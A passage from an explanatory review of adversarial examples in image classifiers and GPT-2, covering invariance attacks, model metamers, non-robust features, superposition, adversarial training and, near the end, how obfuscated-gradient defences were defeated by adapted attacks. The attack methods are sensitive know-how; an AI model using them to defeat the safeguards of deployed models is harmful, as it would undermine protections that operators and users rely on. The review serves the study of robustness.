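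A shortage of training data can't fully explain this. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a reversible network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 10, in 100 dimensions. The network reached 100% accuracy, but they could still move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its answer. They blame the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which does little to make a network learn more features once a few, such as the texture of a cat's fur, identify the label. To fix this, they add a second classifier that predicts the label from z_n and train the network to make that classifier fail, which pushes information about the label into the scores.

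These pictures differ from A as much as one photograph differs from another, so the experiments do not test small perturbations. But they show that two pictures with identical scores can have nothing in common that a person would recognise.

### Training for a larger budget

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for excessive invariance within a perturbation budget. A change of at most ε to a correctly classified input x is an invariance attack if

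f(x\*) = f(x), but the correct answer to x\* differs from the correct answer to x.

The classifier that always answers "3" fails this test once the allowed perturbation is large enough to turn a 3 into another digit. Tramèr and colleagues argue that training against ordinary attacks pushes networks towards the same fault of keeping their answer when the correct answer has changed.

For each MNIST digit, the researchers' program searched slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits for the closest match, then altered the original towards it within a limit on the change per pixel. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the program succeeded on 21 of 100 digits with a limit of 0.3 and on 37 with a limit of 0.4. One of the researchers also altered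 digits by hand and succeeded on 88% at 0.4.

The table shows how often each network agreed with people on digits that people now labelled differently.

| Network | Untouched digits | Altered by up to 0.3 | Altered by up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training at 0.3 | 99% | 0% | 16% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99% | 14% | 18% |
| Analysis by synthesis, pixels rounded to black or white | 99% | 0% | 8% |

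The last two rows are the generative classifiers of Schott and colleagues, so modelling the whole digit did not prevent the fault. The 0.3 column is based on only about 20 digits, and the ordinary network also did badly. The adversarially trained network was not meant to withstand changes of 0.4.

A mathematical guarantee did not help either. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network that was proven to keep the same label on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On their 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%, about what guessing would achieve. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network's label would stay the same even when the alteration had changed the correct label.

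They also trained a series of networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4. As the budget grew, the networks became more robust to ordinary attacks but agreed with people less often on the invariance attacks. The added robustness did not extend beyond the training budget, and a network trained at 0.3 had little robustness to ordinary attacks at 0.4. The added vulnerability to invariance attacks did extend beyond it, and a network trained at 0.2 was already more vulnerable than an undefended network to invariance attacks of 0.3 and above.

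According to Tramèr and colleagues, such a network can still do well on ordinary test digits because some features are very stable and predict the label in the dataset, but have little to do with the task. One example is the number of pixels brighter than half the maximum. Nearly every MNIST pixel is close to black or white, so a change of 0.4 rarely moves one across the midpoint. In MNIST this count is a fairly good clue to whether a digit is an 8, although it would presumably be a poor one for handwriting in general.

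A simplified version of their mathematical model shows how this misleads a tester. Let the label z be +1 or −1. The feature x₁ = z/2 defines the label. A second feature, x₂, is either z or −z. It matches the label only 50.5% of the time in the wider world, but 95% of the time in the dataset, because cleaning removed most of the exceptions. A perturbation of just over 0.5 can reverse the sign of x₁, while reversing x₂ takes more than 1. With perturbations of up to ε = 0.99, a classifier that uses x₁ has a robust accuracy of 0% on the dataset, and one that uses x₂ has 95%. A tester who prefers the more robust classifier therefore picks the one that uses the wrong feature.

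These results depend on allowing large changes. A change of 0.3 is almost ten times the 8/255 usually allowed for photographs, and the correct answer is much less likely to change at 8/255. But Tramèr and colleagues point out that some CIFAR-10 defences aimed to withstand changes of 32/255, and cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled human labellers. They also prove that no simple choice of distance will remove the problem. A distance that always put images with the same correct label closer together than images with different labels would solve the classification task, because a program could give each image the label of its nearest neighbour.

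Their results concern a network's final answers, and they acknowledge that internal activations can behave in the opposite way. Engstrom and colleagues found that pictures with matching activations looked more alike for robust networks than for ordinary ones.

### Pictures and sounds that match only for the model

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested how far this holds with human judges. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to an observer, such as two mixtures of light that appear the same colour. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural image or sound at a chosen stage of a network.

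To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues recorded the network's activations for a natural image, then adjusted random noise by gradient descent until it produced matching activations. They kept a metamer only if its activations were far closer to the original's than those of random pairs of training examples are to each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the original. Like Engstrom and colleagues, they added no assumptions about what natural images look like.

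In each image experiment, about 20 people sorted natural images and metamers into 16 categories. If a network ignores only what people ignore, people should recognise its metamers. For ten networks with ordinary training, people did well on metamers from early stages but were nearly at chance on those from the latest stages, many of which looked like noise. The same happened with networks trained without labels and with speech networks, for which participants had to identify a spoken word.

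People recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks significantly better than those from ordinary networks, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not improve recognition. The improvement from adversarial training supports the view that robust models have more readable features. But people did not fully recognise the late-stage metamers of any network, and the 16-way choice overstates how well they did, because a person can guess correctly from a badly distorted picture.

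A model's robustness was a poor guide to how recognisable its metamers were. Across 26 visual models, the two had a rank correlation of 0.73, but this mostly reflected the gap between models with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant (P = 0.099), though with so few models a moderate relationship remains possible. A more direct comparison used two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One filtered out fine detail before shrinking its internal maps, and the other began with a stage modelled on the first visual area of the brain. People recognised the first version's metamers much better. Feather and colleagues concluded that something in the adversarial training procedure, rather than robustness itself, makes metamers recognisable.

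Other networks also failed to recognise the metamers of ordinary networks. Much of what each network ignores therefore seems peculiar to that network, and two networks with similar accuracy on natural images may be insensitive to very different changes in an image.

### Performance, competence and artefacts

Sceptics also doubt that failures reveal much about how a model works. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what someone can do under favourable conditions, from performance, what they actually do when other factors interfere. Noam Chomsky made the distinction famous in linguistics. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* gives the extreme example that blocking someone's view of a page does not take away their ability to read.

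In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between competence and performance to comparisons of people and machines. According to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, he argued that a system's performance on a task may not reflect its underlying competence, because testers administer tasks differently to people and machines. The paper also cites work by Hu and Frank showing that incidental demands of a task can hide a model's abilities. A language model that fails reworded mathematics problems may therefore still be able to do the mathematics, since the rewording may have disrupted only how it reads the question.

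Resisting a perturbation also reveals little about how a system decides what it is looking at. A person is unaffected when every pixel of the panda photograph moves by one brightness step, largely because the eye does not register so small a change. A network that rounds its input to coarse brightness levels might gain similar protection without understanding pandas any better.

Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, questions whether adversarial examples are errors of understanding. The research he reviews suggests that networks may be detecting features that are useful for prediction but that people can't make sense of. These features might be real properties of the world or artefacts of the way networks process their input. Lens flare in a photograph, for example, is an artefact of the way light scatters inside the camera,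 and someone who knows this does not mistake it for an object in the scene or conclude that the camera is broken.

Excessive sensitivity to fine detail, which Buckner also discusses, can't be the whole explanation for these attacks. If it were, removing noise from an image or rotating it should disrupt them. This worked against some early perturbed images, including the panda, but attackers then found patches and nonsense images that survived such treatment. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the longer version of his argument, Buckner notes that scientists use these networks to detect planets around other stars and to predict how proteins fold. If a network correctly predicts the folding of new proteins from a pattern that no person can see, the pattern isn't a mistake just because people can't see it. Until someone can tell artefacts from real but unfamiliar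 features, a changed label doesn't show that the network has misunderstood its input.

Researchers who try to explain individual decisions face a related difficulty. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the outcome, for example that a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned 3,000 euros more. Browne and Swift point out in *Semantics and explanation* that such explanations are formally equivalent to adversarial examples, since both are changes to the input that alter the output. The applicant can understand a difference of 3,000 euros, but faint changes to thousands of pixels don't help people understand a decision. Browne and Swift attribute the difference to the meaning of the change, which the perturbation alone does not supply.

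### Separate requirements in law and standards

The EU's AI Act treats robustness and transparency as separate requirements for high-risk systems. *Article 13* requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. *Article 15* covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It places errors, faults and inconsistencies under robustness, and adversarial examples under cybersecurity, alongside poisoned training data. Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret the robustness and cybersecurity requirements as demanding resilience against disruptions to performance, and a system can be resilient in this way without anyone knowing how it works.

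Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness that the provider tested and that users can expect. It separately lists information that helps to explain or interpret the output, so a good robustness score doesn't meet that requirement.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those whose reach or abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, their providers must carry out and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce such risks. The article has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, according to its notice on enforcement powers.

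Articles 13 and 15 do not apply yet. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 makes them apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leave the wording of both articles unchanged, but they add that systems meeting certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A provider can therefore satisfy the rule on adversarial examples through that act and still have to meet Article 13 separately.

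NIST's risk framework separates transparency from explanation. It also lists "secure and resilient" as a separate characteristic and discusses robustness under another, "valid and reliable". Texts like this show that a system can be subject to several distinct requirements, but they are not evidence about neural networks, in which robustness and readable features might still tend to occur together.

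### What a failure can refute

The best reply to the sceptics accepts that a stable answer is weak evidence about a model's workings, and holds that an unstable one can refute a specific claim about them. Suppose someone claims that a classifier's answer depends only on a property P of the input. Then

if P(x′) = P(x), f(x′) must equal f(x).

One pair of inputs with the same P but different answers refutes the claim that a model's answer depends only on P. Pairs with the same answer don't prove the claim, however many there are. For example, someone might claim that a classifier tells bees from flies by the insect alone. Casper and colleagues' classifier labeled a bee as a fly because of a traffic light, which refutes this claim if the insect was still clearly visible.

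Invariance attacks can refute the claim that a model responds to a property. The provably robust network kept its answer when people saw one digit turn into another, so it did not reliably track the features people use to tell digits apart. Feather and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in their own test, where failing rules a model out as a description of human perception but passing "reveals little", because a model that merely copied its input would pass.

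The objections about competence and artefacts also don't undermine this use of perturbations. The claim about the bee concerns what the classifier used on that picture, so it holds even if the classifier could do better under other conditions. If a faint pattern changes a label, the classifier was not relying only on the shapes that people see, whether the pattern is an artefact or a real feature of the world. The test requires the perturbation to leave P unchanged, which is easier to check for a traffic light in the background than for the wording of a question. It also doesn't show what the classifier relied on instead. The classifier might have responded to the traffic light's colours, round lamps or outline, and separating these takes further experiments.

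## What a successful perturbation reveals about a model's features

A perturbation containing a recognizable object, such as a traffic light, gives the tester something to investigate, while faint speckle does not. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why speckle changes a network's label, and each implies something different about the network's features.

| Proposed cause | What the perturbation does | What a changed label would reveal |
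|---|---|---|
| Geometry of high-dimensional data | Crosses a boundary that lies close to almost every input | Nothing about particular features |
| Non-robust features | Adds or removes a faint pattern that goes with a label in real data | A pattern that this network, and probably others, learned from the data |
| Superposition | Activates many unrelated features whose directions overlap | How the network packs its features together |
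| Model-specific bugs | Hits an irregularity in one trained network | A quirk of that network |

Several of these causes may affect the same network. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about thousands of tiny weights is compatible with all of them, because it explains how small changes add up but not why a network is sensitive to changes in some directions and not others.

### Geometry

The geometric account makes no assumptions about what a classifier has learned. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth generative model makes every image from a code drawn from a normal distribution in many dimensions. Any classifier then divides the codes into regions, one per label. In the simplest case of two equally common labels, a theorem about normal distributions implies that at most 2(1 − Φ(η)) of the codes lie further than η from the boundary,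 where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For η = 2 this is 4.6%. A typical code with 1,000 entries has a length of about 32, so more than 95% of images are a comparatively small step from one with the other label, and a smooth generator turns a small step in the code into a small change in the image. The bound also applies to people, since they too sort images into labels. People hardly ever change their labels under perturbations of the size testers use, so for photographs the steps that the theorem guarantees must usually be larger than those perturbations.

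### Patterns in the data that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks are fragile because they learn patterns that really do predict the label. For two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it goes with the label on average:

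average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after the worst change δ within the budget:

average of [ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on unaltered images but not under attack. Suppose a faint texture has an average y · f(x) of 0.3, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and f(x) is the feature's value, and an attacker can shift f by 1. The worst-case average is then −0.7, so on average the texture points to the wrong label. Ordinary training does not discourage a model from using this texture, because it rewards a feature only for predicting the label on unaltered images.

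To test whether such features exist in real datasets, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training image a new label and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network agreed with the label. A photograph labeled "cat" might still look like a dog to people. They then trained a new network from scratch on only these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on an unaltered ImageNet subset |
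|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the harder test. If every dog is labeled "horse", a network that learned only from the visible shapes would call dogs horses and get almost every real photograph wrong. The new network must therefore have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned also held for real photographs. In the random version, the perturbations may also add traces of ordinary visible features. In a follow-up analysis that the paper cites, such leakage alone gave a small amount of accuracy.

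On this account, a network that calls the perturbed dog a cat is responding to a real sign of cats that people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on such signs, an explanation of its decisions can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They add that forcing visualisations to look natural hides features the model uses.

Their account also predicts that attacks carry over between networks, because networks trained on similar data will learn similar faint patterns. The researchers trained five network designs on images perturbed to fool a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

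### Perturbations that teach nothing

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that all adversarial examples arise this way, and they cite a counterexample by Preetum Nakkiran. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both sets of experiments. With ordinary perturbations on CIFAR-10, the new networks reached 62.0% accuracy when the new labels were random, close to the original result, and 33.4% when the old label determined the new one, about ten points below the original. They then used Nakkiran's attack, which searches for a change that fools one network without changing the answers of separately trained copies. Networks trained on those images reached 11.3% and 7.8%, about chance. These perturbations had changed labels just as reliably, but they contained nothing that helps classify real photographs.

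Perturbations designed not to transfer are also fragile. Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the altered images, as they had done with the training images. The network still gave ordinary adversarial examples the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. For examples designed not to transfer, it gave the attacker's label 3.9% of the time and went back to the original label 85.7% of the time.

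Most attacks fall between these extremes, so Crawford and colleagues devised a score for how much a perturbation relies on features that networks share. They trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting weights, measured how much a perturbation changed the four networks' average output, and divided this change by the typical difference between real images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the perturbation changes the other networks' output about as much as replacing the image with a real one of the other class would, and a score near 0 means it affects only the attacked network.

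At a budget of 1/255, 64.3% of the successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored below 0.1, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. Faint perturbations therefore often exploit quirks of one network, while perturbations at the usual budget of 8/255 almost always work through something the copies have in common. Against an adversarially trained network, 36.6% still scored below 0.1 at 8/255, and the share fell to 3.5% only at 32/255. Computing the score takes four extra training runs, which is practical on CIFAR-10 but impractical for a large language model.

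Another result complicates the idea that features belong to the data. Ilyas and colleagues had altered training images to keep only what an adversarially trained network responds to, and ordinary training on this "robustified" set produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues tried this, the resulting network kept 42.2% accuracy against perturbations of size 3/255, compared with 3.7% after training on the original images. But at 8/255 it kept only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network, and most of the successful attacks scored high on their measure. The network had learned new non-robust features from images meant to contain none. Crawford and colleagues conclude that features depend on how a network processes the input as well as on the dataset.

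### Interference between overlapping features

Superposition offers a different reason why networks share weaknesses. With every feature direction v_i scaled to length 1, a layer's activations are h = Σ a_i v_i, where a_i is how active feature i is. Later layers read feature j by projecting h onto its direction:

v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i), summed over all i ≠ j

The first term is the feature itself. The sum is interference from every other active feature, weighted by how much its direction overlaps with v_j. On natural inputs few features are active at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can choose an input that slightly activates many features whose contributions all shift the reading of feature j in the direction the attacker wants. For example, a hundred features that each have an activation of 0.05 and an overlap of 0.1 add 0.5 to the reading.

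Stevinson and colleagues derived the best attack for a simple linear network. Its input holds evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses the input into a few numbers and scores class c by projecting them onto a class direction w_c. A change δ to the input shifts the difference between the scores of classes k and j by

Σ δ_i v_i · (w_k − w_j)

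where v_i is the direction into which input i feeds. For a change of fixed length, this sum is largest when each δ_i is proportional to v_i · (w_k − w_j). The attack therefore moves every input in proportion to its overlap with the difference between the two class directions, whether or not that input has anything to do with either class.

Five classes in two dimensions make a convenient example. Suppose each class has one input, the network feeds and reads class i along the same direction v_i, and the five directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.31. The others are 144° apart and overlap by cos 144° = −0.81. To turn class 1 into class 2, the best changes are in these proportions:

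| Input | Overlap with class 2 | Overlap with class 1 | Change (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.12 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −1.12 |

Inputs 3 and 5 move the most, although they are evidence for neither class. If the inputs start at 1.0, 0.8, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, the network scores class 1 at 0.85 and class 2 at 0.72, so it answers correctly. Adding 0.05 times the changes in the table gives inputs of roughly 0.97, 0.83, 0.36, 0.30 and 0.24. Class 1 still has the most evidence, but the network now scores it at 0.77 and class 2 at 0.80. An attacker who could change only inputs 1 and 2 would have to make them equal, which takes a change nearly twice as long as the shortest successful attack and makes the correct answer ambiguous.

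The changes to inputs 3 and 5 would baffle a person who saw only the perturbation, but anyone who knew the pentagon could have predicted them exactly. If superposition is the cause, a perturbation that looks like noise may still contain precise information about how the network arranges its features.

### Tests of the superposition account

Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with the perturbations that projected gradient descent found. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for networks with six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, while random directions scored about 0. The high agreement is not very surprising in a linear network, because the gradient that the attack follows points in nearly the predicted direction whenever two classes compete closely. A version with a nonlinear output stage gave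 almost the same figures, which is stronger evidence for the prediction.

Their controls give stronger support, and are unusually clean because the researchers could recompute the toy task's correct answer after each perturbation. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it gave each class a direction at right angles to the others. None of 1,000 attacks on this network succeeded, because any change that altered its answer also altered the correct one. With two dimensions, robust accuracy was 98.7% for two classes and fell to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. When they forced one class direction to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

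They also varied how often classes appeared together in the training data. With independent inputs, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. Linking classes in pairs raised this to 33%. When neighbouring classes in a ring tended to appear together, the networks learned almost the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

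This makes transfer harder to interpret. Crawford and colleagues take a perturbation that affects sibling networks as a sign that it exploits predictive patterns in the data. But in the toy task, where every input is reliable evidence for its class and the data contain no faint patterns, nearly all attacks transfer once the networks arrange their features alike. A perturbation that works on many networks could therefore reflect either a pattern in the data or a shared way of packing features.

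Stevinson and colleagues placed a narrow layer just before the final scores of vision transformers that classify images. They used only the final layer's weights to predict which other classes' scores an attack would raise or lower as a side effect. For example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one per class. In networks without the narrow layer, stronger weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions the representation really used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

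These experiments explain the pattern of an attack better than they explain its success. Under attack at 2/255, the transformers kept 11.5% accuracy with a two-dimensional layer and 13.8% with a ten-dimensional layer. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that the attacks do not simply exploit a shortage of capacity, since accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures fell sharply as the layer narrowed. But the small difference also means that reducing the overlap in the final layer hardly protected the network. The remaining weakness may come from superposition in earlier layers or from another cause. The researchers state that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

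### Changing superposition and changing robustness

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition, the representation of more features than a network has dimensions, may be the primary cause of adversarial vulnerability. They tested whether each affects the other in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. These networks use more superposition when features are rarely active, because such features seldom overlap. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks with different levels of feature activity and attacked them with perturbations one-tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs.

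Gorton and Lewis then tested the reverse, whether adversarial training changes superposition. It lowered the number of features per dimension, and the ordinary networks had about twice as much interference between features as the robust ones. Robust networks were also often harder to attack than ordinary networks with the same amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of features matters as well as their number, which agrees with the pentagon example, where the attack depends on which features are next to each other.

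Superposition can't be measured directly in a real network because the network's true features are unknown. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 image classifiers with four levels of adversarial training and used reconstruction error as a proxy. At equal sparsity, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks better, which the researchers interpret as less superposition. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 autoencoder features on average, while images attacked with projected gradient descent activated 351. Images attacked with a single gradient step activated only 128, so not all adversarial inputs activate many more features.

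Both measurements are indirect. A robust network might be easier to reconstruct because it has discarded information, regardless of how much its remaining features overlap. Gorton and Lewis say they have no hypothesis for how reconstruction could improve without less superposition, and acknowledge that they cannot manipulate superposition in a real network to test its effect on robustness.

Gorton and Lewis also offer a rival explanation of the mislabelled-image experiment, in which the perturbations teach a new network because they contain interfering combinations of useful features. The pentagon suggests how this could work. If attacks towards class 2 start equally often from each of the other classes, the average change is proportional to 0.31, 1, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81, which are the weights the network uses to score class 2. A second network that learns to label this pattern "class 2"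 has copied the first network's scoring rule, so it will do as well as the first on unaltered inputs. The version with fixed relabelling is harder to explain this way, because the rest of each input teaches a wrong answer. They ran no experiment on this point.

### Why adversarial training changes representations

If superposition caused most vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska and colleagues tested this on networks of different sizes and found that it does not. Their measure starts from the share p_i of a layer's total sparse-autoencoder activation that belongs to feature i, and computes

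F = exp( −Σ p_i ln p_i )

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one of the four has 97% of the activation and the others 1% each, F is only about 1.2. They measure superposition as the ratio of F to the number of neurons.

Adversarial training as much as doubled F on two-class tasks but cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks, especially in early layers. Single-layer networks with 8 units lost features however easy the task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and prunes existing features when it has little.

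Bereska and colleagues' result for a standard-width ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is hard to reconcile with Gorton and Lewis. The early layers lost up to half of their features, but the number of features in the late layers grew up to fourfold, and it grew even more in networks twice as wide. The two groups used different datasets, budgets and measures, so the disagreement may come from the networks or from how they were measured. Bereska and colleagues warn that their feature counts depend on how the autoencoder was trained and should be used only for comparisons. The counts also reflect how widely activation spreads over features, which can increase without the features overlapping more.

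In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) examined which features adversarial training removes. Elimadi used the toy networks of Gorton and Lewis, but with 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, to represent robust features and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2, to represent non-robust features. The adversarially trained network kept only the 30 strong features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while the ordinary network kept all 100 at the two highest levels. Superposition fell because the adversarially trained network had fewer features to store.

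This result connects the two accounts, because robust training removes non-robust features and losing them reduces overlap. It also weakens the claim that overlap is what makes ordinary networks fragile, since the robust network might be safer only because it stopped using weak signals. However, the result is partly a product of the setup, in which the attack's budget is about 1 or slightly more and a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker can overwhelm any weak feature, so a network trained against that attacker gains little by representing one. Real non-robust features need not be weak in this simple sense, and Elimadi describes the construction as an approximation.

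People may be able to read the gradients of robust networks because these networks have fewer features with less overlap. Bereska and colleagues point out that networks which gain features under adversarial training would be exceptions to this explanation. They suggest that such networks may instead replace shortcuts with richer features closer to human ones, but they did not measure this.

### Simpler representations and smaller circuits

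Robust training may tidy up a network's features without making its computation easier to follow. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (September 2026), Elimadi tested this on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights. Two copies received the same additional billion tokens of training, one in the ordinary way and one with attacks on the vectors that represent the input tokens. Afterwards, the ordinary model correctly completed 99.6% of prompts like "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to", where the answer is "Ann", and the robust model correctly completed 99.4%.

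On this task the robust model used 1,196 autoencoder features at the relevant positions, compared with 1,612, a reduction of 26%. The more demanding comparison was the size of the circuit, the set of connections between the model's components that is enough to produce the behaviour. Elimadi ranked all 32,491 connections by an estimate of their importance, kept the top k at their normal values, and set every other connection to its value on a prompt with the names swapped. Faithfulness is then the share of the model's normal performance that comes back:

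F(k) = (score with k connections − score with none) / (score with all − score with none)

These are the numbers of connections needed for each level:

| Faithfulness required | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The ordinary model needs fewer connections at 70%, the two models tie at 85%, and the robust model needs four to eight times fewer for an almost complete account. All four robust models that passed the quality checks showed this advantage at 90% and 95%, as did a pair trained on a different text collection. Elimadi tried only a few values of k, so each figure is an upper limit and the ties are approximate.

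The result is evidence that robust training can make part of a language model easier to reverse-engineer, although the benefit did not appear at 85%. This evidence comes from one matched task. A second task, completing a range of years, also showed a benefit at 95%, but the robust model was clearly worse at it, and a model may need a smaller circuit simply because it performs a task less well. The method for ranking connections also affects which circuit is found. The experiment does not show that reduced superposition made the circuit smaller, since adversarial training may have changed each separately.

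### An experiment that would decide between the accounts

The missing experiment is to change superposition directly in a large generative model, keep the training data fixed, and see whether the model's robustness changes. Bereska and colleagues list such interventions as future work, including architectural changes that discourage overlap between features. They separately call for tests on language models with billions of weights and on diffusion models.

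Researchers could train several large language models on the same text, varying only how strongly the architecture discourages features from overlapping. Less overlap leaves room for fewer features, so the low-overlap models would need to be larger to predict unaltered text as well as the others. Before any attack, the researchers would record which features overlap in each model. From this they would predict which unrelated features a perturbation should activate and which pairs of models should share weaknesses. They would then run adaptive attacks with the same budget on every model, using questions with known answers. The overlap measure could not come from a single sparse autoencoder, because small perturbations can also change its readings.

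If superposition is the main cause, the low-overlap models should be much harder to attack, and attacks should transfer mainly between models that arrange their features similarly. If non-robust features are the main cause, all the models should remain about equally fragile, since they learned from the same text. In that case, training a fresh model on perturbed, relabelled questions should also teach it something about unaltered ones, even when the attacked model has almost no overlap. A perturbation that affected one model but taught a fresh one nothing would count as a bug. The results could well differ between faint and strong perturbations, as they did for Crawford and colleagues on CIFAR-10, so the researchers would need to repeat the comparison at several strengths.

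## What a failed attack shows

Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the model on the altered input. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because either no perturbation within the budget changes the answer or the search missed one that does. Robust accuracy counts both cases as robustness, so a published figure is only an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy. This ambiguity affects experiments as well as security tests. For example, a researcher who can't change a picture's label by altering its background may conclude that the model ignores the background, when the search was too weak to find a change that works.

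### Gradient masking

Most searches follow gradients, so they fail when the gradient carries no usable information. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as robust against attackers with full access to the network. Seven appeared robust because of gradient masking. Attacks adapted to each defence defeated six of these completely and one partially.

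Some of these defences contain a step with no usable gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces a pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, and the gradient is then zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the real network forwards but replaced the encoding with a smooth function of similar shape when computing the gradient. With changes of up to 0.031, about 8/255, their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, from the 50% the designers had measured.

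Other defences use randomness. Stochastic activation pruning switches off randomly chosen units inside the network on every run, so the gradient from a single run partly reflects chance. The remedy is to average the gradient over several random draws:

∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

Here t is the random part of the computation, E is the average over all its possible values, and t₁ to t_k are the attacker's k draws. The original evaluation of this defence took one step along the gradient from a single draw. Averaging the gradient over ten draws at every step of a longer search reduced accuracy to 0% at a perturbation size of 0.031.

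Long chains of computation also cause masking, because the gradient shrinks or explodes as it passes back through them. PixelDefend uses a generative model to change an image, pixel by pixel, into a similar but more probable one before classifying it. Its designers thought it impractical to attack through the whole chain, and measured 46% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues used an approximate gradient for the clean-up step and reduced accuracy to 9%. For defences with an optimisation loop, they also suggest describing the image by other variables, chosen so that the loop leaves the image unchanged and the gradient can bypass the loop.

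They list five warning signs of masking, each a result that should be impossible if the search works properly:

- A single large step does better than many small ones.
- An attack without access to the weights does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds perturbations that the gradient search missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

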